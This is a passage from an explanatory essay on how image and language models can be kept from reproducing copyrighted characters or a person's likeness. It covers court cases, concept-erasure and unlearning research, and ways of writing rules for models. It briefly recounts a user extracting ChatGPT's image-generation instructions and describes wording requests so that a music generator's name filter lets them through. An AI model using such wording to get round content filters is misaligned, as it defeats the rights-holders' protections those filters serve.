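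呉 argues that courts should examine the request rather than the picture. On this view, a request that copies the original's terms may infringe, but a similar picture obtained with different words does not. This would protect a user who innocently asked for a plumber. It would also let a company supply pictures of Mario to anyone who avoided his name, even though the model was trained on pictures of him.

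### Models that users train themselves

A later case in Hangzhou concerned a platform where users trained models to draw Ultraman. Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI generated content and copyright infringement in China* describes how users uploaded pictures of the character, chose a base model and adjusted it to produce him. The result was a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a larger model draws, which other users could download or train further.

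The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not itself created or distributed the infringing pictures. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court still held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable care to prevent it, and a higher court upheld the ruling. The judges rejected the platform's "safe harbour" defence, which can protect websites from liability for what their users upload.

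The Guangzhou operator could check each picture before sending it to a user. Checking an add-on is harder, because the file contains only numbers and its creator can call it anything. A platform has to look at the add-on's sample pictures and description, or run it and see what it draws. This would have been easy on the Hangzhou platform, which displayed pictures of Ultraman.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

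Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Most of their examples involve users who name a character, such as Darth Vader or Bart Simpson. Warner Bros. also alleges that generic requests, such as one for a "classic comic book superhero battle", produce pictures of its heroes, including Superman and Batman.

The generic examples weaken the argument that the user is responsible. When somebody types "Superman", Midjourney can say that the user chose the character and may have a lawful purpose, such as parody. But if the user asks only for a superhero and gets Superman, the character came from the model and its training images, and the user could hardly be expected to avoid infringing by typing something more general.

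Midjourney's main defence is that training a model on pictures of copyrighted characters is fair use. It has also pointed to lawful reasons for drawing them, including fan art and social commentary. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the company wants to narrow the lawsuit using a recent Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that deliberately promotes infringement.

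Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about evidence. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some of their own uses of AI but rejected broader requests. Midjourney then asked the court to lift a limit that restricted disclosure to pictures and videos meant for consumers, according to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*. It argued that the studios' internal documents could show them training AI on other people's work without a licence. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called such demands a fishing expedition and said the studios wanted only to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to close it down.

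Midjourney also wants every prompt the studios typed into its generator, including those that produced nothing they could complain about. This is reasonable if the studios rely on generic prompts. If their staff tried 20 generic prompts and 15 produced a protected character, the problem is common. If they tried 2,000 and kept the best 15, Midjourney could more plausibly call the results accidents. The complaint's example shows that a generic prompt can produce Superman, but not how often it does.

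On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreed procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data to the studios. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the company must copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. If the files include captions, the studios' experts could count how often the word "superhero" accompanies a picture of Superman, much as He and colleagues did with LAION.

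## Removing a concept from a model, or replacing it

The Guangzhou court did not require changes to the Ultraman generator's training data. But anyone who has a model's files can alter the model after training so that it stops drawing a character. Researchers call this concept erasure. Unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise a forbidden request. Whoever uses it must still decide what to remove, because Ultraman shares his silver skin and red markings with other figures that the model should be able to draw.

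### How erasure works

Suppose a developer wants an image generator to stop drawing Mickey Mouse. They choose a target, usually a phrase such as "Mickey Mouse", and a substitute for the model to draw instead, such as a hamster. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns words into pictures, until a request for Mickey produces what a request for a hamster used to produce. They also list concepts to preserve, such as other cartoon animals, and penalise any change in how the model draws them.

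Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SELECT*, write the whole procedure as one quantity to make as small as possible:

D(new response to target, old response to substitute) + λ × D(new response to preserved concepts, old response to preserved concepts)

D measures how much two responses differ, and λ is the weight given to preservation. If λ is zero, the easiest change to the model may turn every cartoon animal into a hamster, but a very large λ may leave the model still able to produce Mickey.

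The formula contains no definition of Mickey Mouse, so the boundary depends on the examples the developer supplies. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the substitute matters by changing only the substitute for each of ten targets, including Mickey Mouse, Pikachu, the Eiffel Tower and a garbage truck. Substitutes that overlapped with the target did little harm to other concepts but removed less of the target. Unrelated substitutes removed more of it but did the most damage, mostly to concepts close to the target. The best balance came from substitutes that were close to the target but clearly different from it.

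Erasing some concepts also depends more on a good substitute than erasing others. The researchers copied one layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much each layer reduced the target in the original's images. A few layers accounted for most of the effect for "corgi", but the effect for "dog" was spread over many layers, and whether erasure worked depended on the substitute. Celebrities mostly followed the same pattern as "corgi", while artists' styles were more like "dog". This is a correlation, but it suggests that one named character may be easier to remove than a broad subject.

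### What survives and what disappears

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. They chose 79 everyday objects in 11 categories and combined each with three sizes, three colours and three materials, any of which a request could leave out. That gave 64 requests per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. They generated four pictures per request with each model and used four image-recognition models to check the results. These are the figures for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion:

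| What the researchers measured | Before erasure | After erasure, across the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the erased object or its variants that still produced it | About 92% | 23–35% |
| Requests for other things that produced the right thing | About 92% | 53–68% |
| Requests for kinds of vehicle that still produced one after the erasure of "vehicle" | 96% | 92–95% |
| Pictures in which the erased object's attribute appeared on another object | 35–36% | 52–62% |

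Erasing "vehicle" rarely stopped the model from producing a car when asked for one. In seven of the 11 categories, more than 80 per cent of requests for a particular member of the erased category still worked under every method. The lowest figures, between 57 and 66 per cent, were for kitchen and indoor objects. Hart's park keeper knows without a list that a ban on vehicles covers buses, but the edit changed how the model responded to the word "vehicle" and largely left its responses to the words for particular vehicles unchanged.

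Erasure could also remove too much. With all six methods, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to produce a blue chair in one example, though erasing "bird" still allowed a red bird. Erasure did the most damage to the permitted concepts closest to the target. An edit can therefore miss part of the prohibited concept while also blocking permitted ones.

The last row of the table measures attribute leakage. In one case, after the researchers erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird. Image generators use a mechanism called attention to link each word to parts of the picture. With no bench in the picture, the word "wooden" became linked to the bird. Leakage could also affect characters. If a developer erases Mario and a user asks for Mario in his red cap beside another plumber, the cap may end up on the other plumber, who will then remind people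 of Mario.

Erasing all the variants of an object helped, but only when the researchers erased them one at a time. When they removed all 63 variants of "teddy bear" together, the edited models still drew bears, but none did when they removed the variants one after another. That meant 63 removals for one object, and people can describe Mickey in many more ways than by size, colour and material. The study also covered only everyday objects and older generators, so its percentages may not apply to characters in newer ones. Other researchers have recovered supposedly erased concepts from edited models, so erasure alone does not guarantee that a model can no longer produce a concept.

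### Choosing a sibling

Zhang and colleagues' method, SELECT, chooses the substitute and part of the preserved list together. A language model first suggests siblings of the target, meaning concepts in the same category that lack its defining features. For a corgi, these would be other dog breeds.

SELECT then checks how strongly each sibling suggests things associated with the target. A second language model fills the blank in sentences such as "A key visual cue of a beagle is ___". S is the average probability it gives to words associated with corgis, and the score compares the sibling with the corgi itself:

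U = S(sibling) / S(target)

SELECT keeps the siblings with the lowest U because associated words can bring back an erased target. For example, after "blood" is erased, a request that mentions a red stain on a wound may still produce something like blood.

The remaining siblings get a coherence score. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. SELECT replaces the target with the sibling in a set of ordinary requests and averages this ratio over them:

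coherence = perplexity of the original request / perplexity of the altered request

The sibling with the highest coherence becomes the substitute, and the next highest join the preserved list. In this example with invented scores, SELECT keeps three siblings and preserves two:

| Sibling of "corgi" | U | Coherence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dachshund | 0.90 | 1.00 | Dropped |
| Beagle | 0.40 | 0.98 | Substitute |
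| Poodle | 0.35 | 0.95 | Preserved |
| Greyhound | 0.30 | 0.90 | Preserved |

The dachshund shows a weakness in the design. It scores high on U because it also has short legs, so it may be the breed the edit is most likely to damage. But SELECT drops it before choosing what to preserve, so it gets no protection unless the developer lists it separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine targets, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man, and used an image classifier to check 200 pictures for each concept. These are the average results with one erasure method, called SPEED:

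| Substitute | Target still recognised | Synonyms still recognised | Neighbours still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty request | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| General word such as "sky" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% |
| Sibling chosen by SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% |

This is a large improvement in removing the target, with no extra damage to its neighbours. But a language model also suggested the neighbours for the test, so some of them may have been siblings that SELECT deliberately preserved.

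The advantage was smaller when the researchers erased many celebrities at once. With SPEED, the share of pictures in which a detector still recognised an erased celebrity fell from 24.2 to 12.7 per cent. With another method, MACE, it fell only from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent, and recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep dropped from 79.0 to 76.9 per cent. The researchers explain that the siblings of one celebrity may be other celebrities also being erased. A studio removing a hundred of its cartoon animals would have the same problem.

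The replacement may also be copyrighted. A natural sibling for Spider-Man is another superhero, such as Batman, whose owner can also sue. SELECT excludes siblings that conflict with other targets, but this helps only if the developer has listed Batman as a target.

### The most ordinary picture

A generic figure avoids replacing one studio's character with another's. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling GenAI Copyright Issues*, proposed a way to measure how generic a picture is. They define its originality as its average distance from other pictures of the same kind:

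originality = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Each d is the distance between the picture and one of n comparison pictures, computed from the lists of numbers that a model turns them into. Mickey Mouse scores high against ordinary pictures of mice. The score depends on the comparison pictures. Mario, for example, scored higher against pictures of "a mustachioed character" than against pictures made from a full description of his clothes.

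The same measure can pick the most ordinary picture from a batch. Suppose a generator draws three plumbers, A, B and C, and C looks like Mario. If the distance is 0.2 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C, each picture's average distance from the other two is 0.35 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.55 for C. The user receives A because its average is lowest.

Chiba-Okabe and Su's full system, PREGen, adds this choice to prompt rewriting and negative prompts. It writes 20 variations of the rewritten request, generates an image for each and returns the most ordinary one. They tested it on the 50 characters from He and colleagues' study, using three generators. When the request was a character's name, rewriting and negative prompts alone left between 1.3 and 6.7 characters recognisable on average, depending on the generator, while PREGen left between 0.3 and 3.3. When the request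 was a description of about 50 words, PREGen left none on two generators and one on the third. Like He and colleagues, they assumed the character to avoid had already been identified.

The method fails when the model's typical picture is the character itself. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" was strongly associated with Mario. If two of the three plumbers in the example looked like Mario, one of them would probably have the lowest average distance, and the user would receive it. The varied requests are meant to prevent this. The measure also scores the whole picture, whereas a court would separate Mario's protected features from those that any plumber might have. A very ordinary picture is less likely to infringe, but its low score is not a legal defence.

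### A generic double

In *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the developer creates a generic double for each character instead of looking for an existing word such as "hamster". The double is a list of numbers that the image generator uses in place of the character's name. A training program adjusts these numbers so that the double produces roughly the same outline as the character, and therefore fits the same place in the scene, but reproduces the character's details poorly.

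The program can work toward both goals because a diffusion model settles a picture's layout in its early steps and the details later. When a request contains the character's name, the generator starts with that name and switches to the double once the layout has mostly stopped changing. A user who asked for Snoopy on a beach would get the beach with a different animal in Snoopy's place.

Li and colleagues tested 80 animated characters with 100 pictures each. A recognition model identified the character in 66.9 per cent of the pictures from the unedited generator and 6.0 per cent of those with the double. The rate was 9.5 per cent with the best rival method and 11.1 per cent with negative prompts. The pictures with doubles also kept more of the original scene. Switching to the double from the first step reduced recognition to 3.0 per cent but changed the rest of the picture much more.

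A developer can also choose any point between the double and the character:

numbers used = double + s × (character − double)

The generator uses only the double when s is 0 and the unchanged character when s is 1. The researchers note that some laws and platforms allow moderate similarity, so complete removal may be unnecessary. But no single value of s marks the boundary. Minnie Mouse became recognisable at a low value, and Stitch, the blue alien from a Disney film, at a much higher one. For Stitch and Winnie-the-Pooh, recognition rose sharply within a narrow range of s.

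The generator switches to the double only if the request contains a term on a prepared list. A description that avoids those terms leaves the character's original associations in place. The method is therefore a rule applied to requests, based on a list of terms, though it handles the listed names gracefully. Li and colleagues also used their doubles as substitutes in methods that change the model itself. With one method, the recognition rate fell from 36.0 to 13.6 per cent, but with MACE it rose from 9.0 to 17.5 per cent.

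### Facts that follow from other facts

Developers also try to remove facts from language models, for example to protect someone's privacy, and call this unlearning. An extra problem with language models is that they may hold other facts from which anyone can work out the removed one.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with three facts about an invented family:

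- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

If a developer removes only the first fact, a user can deduce it by asking about the other two. In a real family, the deduction would be a good guess but not certain, because Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother. Deep unlearning means removing enough other facts to prevent the deduction. Here, removing either the fact about Wyatt's father or the one about Camila's husband is enough, so there are two smallest solutions, and neither is logically preferable.

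Real knowledge has more connections than this example, since Wyatt might have a sister whose mother the model can also name. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about their births and jobs, and trained four language models on them. They then tried to remove each of 55 relationships separately, using four unlearning methods. Making a single fact impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten others. No method removed at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts on average while keeping at least 80 per cent of the rest. The methods damaged other family relationships more than facts about birthplaces and jobs, much as the image experiments damaged nearby objects most.

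These were small models, and the family was fictional. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) adds that a test can make unlearning look more successful than it was if the model had learned the fact only weakly.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, worked with much larger models and the Harry Potter novels. In one of their examples, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both, from which the lost fact can be inferred. The researchers search the model for such chains of facts. They then choose facts to remove so that every chain they have found is broken and the model's total confidence in the removed facts is as low as possible.

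Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Either parent is enough to infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so one fact about each parent has to go. Removing the less confident fact in each pair removes a total confidence of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The model would lose both of Ginny's parents but keep Ron's. The surname Weasley would still give most people a strong hint that the two are siblings.

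The researchers chose 100 target facts for each of two models and compared three amounts of removal. The first score below is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if they are all broken. The second is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers the same way as before. The figures are for gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to make the original answers less likely.

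| What the researchers removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and the cheapest set | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Removing every supporting fact broke all of Gemma's chains, but the model also lost all of its nearby answers, and its score on a general reasoning test fell to zero. Removing the minimal set avoided this damage but left many of Gemma's chains at least partly intact. Removing only the targets broke more chains than one might expect, probably because the training also damaged related facts. When the researchers used a small add-on instead of adjusting all of Qwen's weights, removing only the targets scored 0.11.

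The task also became harder as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have found fewer of the chains behind the additional facts.

### Hints scattered through the training data

Keeping a concept out of the training data from the start may not prevent a model from learning it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model could infer something that its training data never stated. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. One distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but several together narrow it to one. After training, the model named the city as Paris and answered other questions about it, without having the distances in its prompt or writing out its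 reasoning.

The effect resembles jigsaw identification, with training combining the pieces. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that models can learn a concept this way even when no single piece of data is enough to identify it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns a related inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it is given later.

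Hints can also evoke much more than they mention. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it belonged to that century, even on topics other than birds. The training data contained only bird names, so a person who checked it for political opinions or old inventions would have found none.

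These experiments show that models can make such inferences, but not how often they would recover a particular secret from ordinary training data. There were many hints about Paris, all concerning the same unnamed city. But hints about a famous character are similarly abundant on the web, in reviews, jokes and photographs of costumes.

### How much else has to go

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes three things that a developer might want to remove: information that appears literally in the training data, latent information that a model can derive from it, and higher-order concepts, which are complex combinations of both. It calls the line between the last two somewhat arbitrary. For Mickey Mouse, the literal information would include captioned pictures of him. The latent information might include the fact that a cartoon mouse with round black ears and red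 shorts is probably Mickey, and the higher-order concepts might include the general ability to draw cartoon animals in that style.

Each stage of removal affects more unrelated requests than the last. Removing the captioned pictures affects few other requests, but the model can still put Mickey together from his parts. Removing the link between his features and his identity also affects other mice with some of those features. A model that could not combine round ears, red shorts and white buttons at all would never draw Mickey, but it would also fail at many requests that have nothing to do with him.

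*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* proposes judging unlearning by what the edited model produces. It rejects the common standard of comparing that model with one retrained without the unwanted data, partly because a model trained without a character's pictures may still draw the character, as CommonCanvas did. The paper proposes two limits. For requests about permitted concepts, the output should be acceptable at least 1 − α of the time. For requests about the restricted concept, the model should fail to produce it at least β of the time. A developer could set α at 5 per cent and β at 99 per cent, then test samples of both kinds of request.

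This definition tests for both misses and overblocking, and the developer can meet the limits either by changing the model or by filtering its pictures. But the guarantee applies only to requests similar to those in the samples, and users may describe Mickey in ways the developer did not sample. Someone also has to decide what counts as producing the concept. If only a picture of Mario counts, a model can meet both limits and still draw a different character in a red cap and blue overalls who reminds nearly everyone of Mario.

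## Writing the boundary as an instruction to a model

A developer who promises that a model will fail to produce Mario 99 per cent of the time has to explain which pictures count as Mario. For a language model, that explanation is usually a few sentences of ordinary English, and whoever writes them faces the choices that divided the judges in Vanna White's case.

### Five drafts of one rule

Nora Pell, an invented quiz-show host, has presented *Nine Doors* for twenty years. She always wears a green sequinned gown and stands in front of a board with nine numbered doors. A company whose AI model writes text and makes pictures wants to stop customers from using her fame to sell things without her consent, but allow everything else.

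The company considers six outputs. The last two columns of the table contain invented measurements. One is an image-comparison program's score, from 0 to 1, for each picture's similarity to photographs of Pell. The other is the share of television quiz viewers who name her when an interviewer asks whom, if anyone, the output brings to mind.

| Output | Where it would appear | What the company wants | Similarity | Viewers who name Pell |
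|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic portrait of Pell in her gown | Phone advertisement | Block | 0.95 | 97% |
| Caricature of Pell | Magazine article mocking her | Allow | 0.60 | 90% |
| Robot in her gown at the game board | Phone advertisement | Block | 0.45 | 75% |
| Unnamed woman in a similar gown | Clothes catalogue | Allow | 0.75 | 12% |
| Empty game board | Poster for a school quiz | Allow | 0.10 | 35% |
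| News report that names Pell | Newspaper website | Allow | No picture | 100% |

It then tries five drafts of the rule:

| Draft | Wording | Misses | Overblocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | Do not produce anything that contains the name Nora Pell. | Portrait, robot | News report |
| Feature list | Do not show Nora Pell's face, a green sequinned gown or a board of nine numbered doors. | None | Caricature, woman in gown, empty board |
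| Similarity score | Do not produce a picture that scores 0.7 or more for similarity to our photographs of Nora Pell. | Robot | Woman in gown |
| Recognition test | Do not produce anything that would lead at least half of adults who watch television quizzes to name Nora Pell when asked whom it brings to mind. | None | Caricature, news report |
| Recognition test with exceptions | As above, but allow news, comment and satire about her unless it advertises a product. | None | None |

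The name list blocks neither advertisement, because neither contains her name. The feature list blocks both, but it also stops a shop from showing a green gown. It blocks the caricature only if an exaggerated face still counts as Pell's, a question the judges in White's case left open. The company could require two of the features together, which would allow the gown and the board, but would also allow a portrait of Pell in a plain jacket.

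Changing the threshold doesn't fix the similarity score, because to block the robot, the company would have to block every picture that scores 0.45 or more. That would include the caricature and the woman in the catalogue, who looks much more like Pell than the robot does.

The recognition test handles the robot and the catalogue correctly because it measures what people think of. But a company that set the threshold at a third of viewers instead of half would block the empty board, and a company that asked only regular viewers of *Nine Doors* might block it too. The test also doesn't measure why somebody is showing Pell, so it blocks the caricature and the news report until the company adds exceptions.

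The last draft gets all six right, but its author wrote it knowing the answers. If Pell's own broadcaster asked for a poster for the next series, the model would refuse, because the draft has no exception for consent. The answers are also disputable. Judge Alarcon would have allowed the robot, so by his standard every draft that blocks it overblocks.

A model applying the recognition test can't survey viewers, so it has to predict their answers. If it predicts 45 per cent recognition for the robot, it will allow the robot. It also can't check a customer's purpose, and a customer who calls the portrait satire could later use it in an advertisement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses a similar problem in politics. In one example, a user gives personal details and asks the model to change their mind about a candidate. The document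 rejects tailored persuasion even when users request it for themselves, because anyone could get round the policy by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

### Three adjectives in place of a name

A model can refuse a request that names Pell, or it can draw something else. OpenAI once took the second approach with artists in its instructions to ChatGPT for making pictures. *Beyond Imitation* (Taylor, 2024) quotes these instructions, which a user extracted in 2023. ChatGPT could name an artist in a request to the image generator only if the artist's latest work dated from before 1912. For anyone more recent, it had to replace the name with "three adjectives that capture key aspects of the style", add an artistic movement or era, and mention the artist's main medium.

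OpenAI had told ChatGPT to evoke an artist's style without naming the artist. If a user asked for a painting of a swimming pool in the style of David Hockney, ChatGPT might ask the image generator for a bright, flat, sunlit pool in acrylic, in the manner of 1960s pop art. People who know Hockney's pool paintings would still think of him at once.

Three adjectives can narrow the field a long way. Suppose the image generator has learned the styles of 10,000 artists, and each adjective independently fits one artist in ten:

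10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10

If the movement fits two of those ten artists and the medium fits only one of the two, one artist remains. Real adjectives overlap, as "bright" and "sunlit" do, so they usually rule out fewer artists than this. But OpenAI had asked for the adjectives that best captured the style, and those are also the most likely to identify the artist.

The instruction makes more sense if OpenAI wanted to keep living artists' names out of its product but didn't mind people borrowing their styles. Taylor recommends a similar technique, arguing that a list of stylistic elements leaves more room for interpretation than a name and lets the user change some of them. To get a song like Taylor Swift's from Suno, a music generator that rejects musicians' names, Taylor asked for "Contemporary country pop with elements of indie rock and a female singer", a description that fits many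 singers.

The method works much less well for Pell. A request for a glamorous host in a sequinned green gown in front of nine doors complies with the name list, but the resulting picture could easily fail the recognition test.

### Measuring disagreement between judges

Several models can apply the same sentence differently, and entropy measures how much they disagree. If p is the share of models that say an output breaks the rule and q is the share that say it doesn't, then:

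entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when ten models all agree. When they split 5 to 5, it is 1, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, because a randomly chosen model's verdict is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A 9 to 1 split gives about 0.47. Among the judges in Tobia's vehicle experiment who relied on their own understanding, entropy was 0 for the bus and close to 1 for the canoe. Ten models told only to "respect Nora Pell's rights" might agree about the news report, split 9 to 1 over the woman in the gown, and split 5 to 5 over the robot.

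*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used entropy to study how consistently models read written rules. The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution, or list of principles, that Anthropic published for its AI model Claude in 2023, and reworded them as commands. Under Anthropic's original method, a model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then judges which of two answers follows them better, and the developer trains the model on the results. If the judging model reads a principle inconsistently, the training becomes inconsistent too.

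Five freely available models judged whether answers in real ChatGPT conversations complied with each of the 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in 86 per cent of conversations.

The researchers then used 5,000 conversations to test the five rules that caused the most disagreement, with and without instructions to the models on how to interpret them. They adapted twelve such instructions from the theories and maxims that American judges use. One was to stay close to the text, another to follow the rule's purpose, and another to treat any list as complete. The table shows the instruction that reduced entropy most for each rule.

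| What the rule required | Entropy with no instruction | Most effective instruction | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | Treat any list as complete | 0.55 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Give every word some effect | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | Treat any list as complete | 0.43 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | Follow the purpose, or reconcile the rule's parts (tied) | 0.40 |
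| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | Reconcile the rule's parts | 0.42 |

Interpretive instructions helped, but no single one was best for every rule. For the rule about human control, telling the models to follow the rule's purpose left entropy at 0.66, no better than giving no interpretive instruction. Much disagreement remained. With five judges, a 4 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.72, so even an average of 0.40 is equivalent to one judge dissenting in 55 per cent of the conversations.

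For Pell, the instruction about lists determines whether the model should block the robot. If the company writes "do not use Nora Pell's name, face or voice" and adds that the list is complete, the model should allow the robot. If the company tells the model to follow the rule's purpose instead, the model should block it, as Judge Goodwin would have done. If the company doesn't choose, the outcome depends on the model's own tendencies. The five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though less so for some rules, which suggests that they might block the robot. None of the 56 rules dealt with likeness, so this is only a guess.

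### Rewriting a rule until the judges agree

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules themselves. They had one model judge each conversation twelve times, with a different interpretive instruction each time, and treated its verdicts as those of twelve judges. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules on which these judges disagreed most.

The researchers tested two ways of producing the new wording. In the simpler one, they showed the smaller model three conversations that had divided the judges, asked for ten new versions of the rule, kept the version with the lowest entropy, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward:

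reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average entropy) + β × closeness to the original wording

A higher β discourages large edits. Closeness depends on how many characters the model has changed, which is a crude guide to meaning because adding "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse what a sentence means.

These are the best revisions, with average entropy on the 5,000 conversations:

| Original rule: the answer must | Revised rule: the answer must | Before | After |
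|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
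| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the revisions turn a duty into a ban, which probably explains much of the improvement. Under the original rule to discourage torture, judges have to decide whether an omelette recipe complies even though it doesn't mention torture. The recipe clearly complies with a ban on promoting torture. But the ban is also weaker, because it allows a neutral description of torture, which the original rule arguably doesn't.

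Seven people compared the rules before and after revision, and most found no substantial change of meaning in the versions in the table. The simpler method did worse, with a majority agreeing that the meaning had survived in only one of its five revisions. Its version of the rule about long-term risks required every answer to include at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Two judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a rhyme, but the revised rule no longer has much to do with long-term risks to humanity.

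Agreement therefore doesn't show that a reading is right, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the reading that the rule's author intended. Entropy is also the same whether ten judges all approve an output or all reject it. For Pell, the name list would score a perfect 0, since any program can check for a name, yet it makes three mistakes in six cases.

A low average can also hide disagreement about the cases that matter. The 5,000 conversations were a random sample of ordinary ones. If 100 of them had concerned a person's likeness, and the judges had split evenly on those but agreed on the rest, the average entropy would have been 100/5,000, or 0.02. The company would learn more by measuring entropy on cases involving robots, gowns and caricatures.

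### Policies that a model reads each time

A developer can use a written rule to train a model, or have the model read the rule with every request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works the second way. It takes a developer's policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that some AI systems also consult written specifications before they answer.

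This makes a rule easy to correct. If the broadcaster complained about its poster, the company could add an exception for consent the same day. With a filter trained on examples, such as the one for Elsa and Doraemon, the company would need new examples and another round of training. But reasoning through a policy takes computing time on every request, and different models may apply the same wording differently. Because gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, it could check a customer's request or a written description of the robot but not the finished picture.

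### Decided cases and borrowed law

The company could also give the model past decisions to follow, as courts follow precedents. Kolt and colleagues mention research on building collections of such decisions to guide AI systems. The six outputs and the company's verdicts on them could start such a collection. If a customer asks for a parrot in a green sequinned gown in front of nine doors, to advertise birdseed, the model should refuse because the robot is an obvious precedent.

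The case would be harder if the customer wanted the robot for a magazine article mocking Pell. The picture would resemble the one the company blocked, but its purpose would match that of the caricature the company allowed. If the company has stored only its verdicts, the model has to decide which resemblance matters. It is fairly clear that the new picture is allowed if the company also recorded that it blocked the earlier one for selling phones.

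Precedents help much less with new cues. Suppose Pell says "mind the draught" whenever a contestant opens a door, and a window company wants the phrase on its vans. None of the six decisions involves a phrase. To apply the recognition test, the model needs to know how many people connect those words with Pell, which it can't learn from rulings on gowns, however many there are.

Kolt and colleagues count this use of past decisions as part of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow appropriate legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three approaches: making systems comply with the content of laws, adapting legal methods of interpretation to guide their decisions, and using legal concepts as a model for making them reliable and trustworthy.

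If the company told its model to obey the law on likeness, it would have to choose which jurisdiction's law. Pell might live in California, the customer in New York, and the servers could be in Ireland. California's common law could make the robot unlawful, while New York's statute, which did not protect the Naked Cowboy's costume, probably would not. For cartoon characters, the Guangzhou court's standard of substantial similarity would set another boundary. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the servers, developer, user and people affected as possible grounds for choosing, and say AI systems will need to work out which law applies before they can follow it. They regard legal compliance as a minimum, so the company could still protect Pell more than any of these laws requires.

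### Leaving it to the model's judgment

A company that cannot foresee every indirect reference to a prohibited concept, such as a slogan on a van, might prefer to explain what it wants and let the model judge the cases it did not anticipate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, moves in this direction. It states that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

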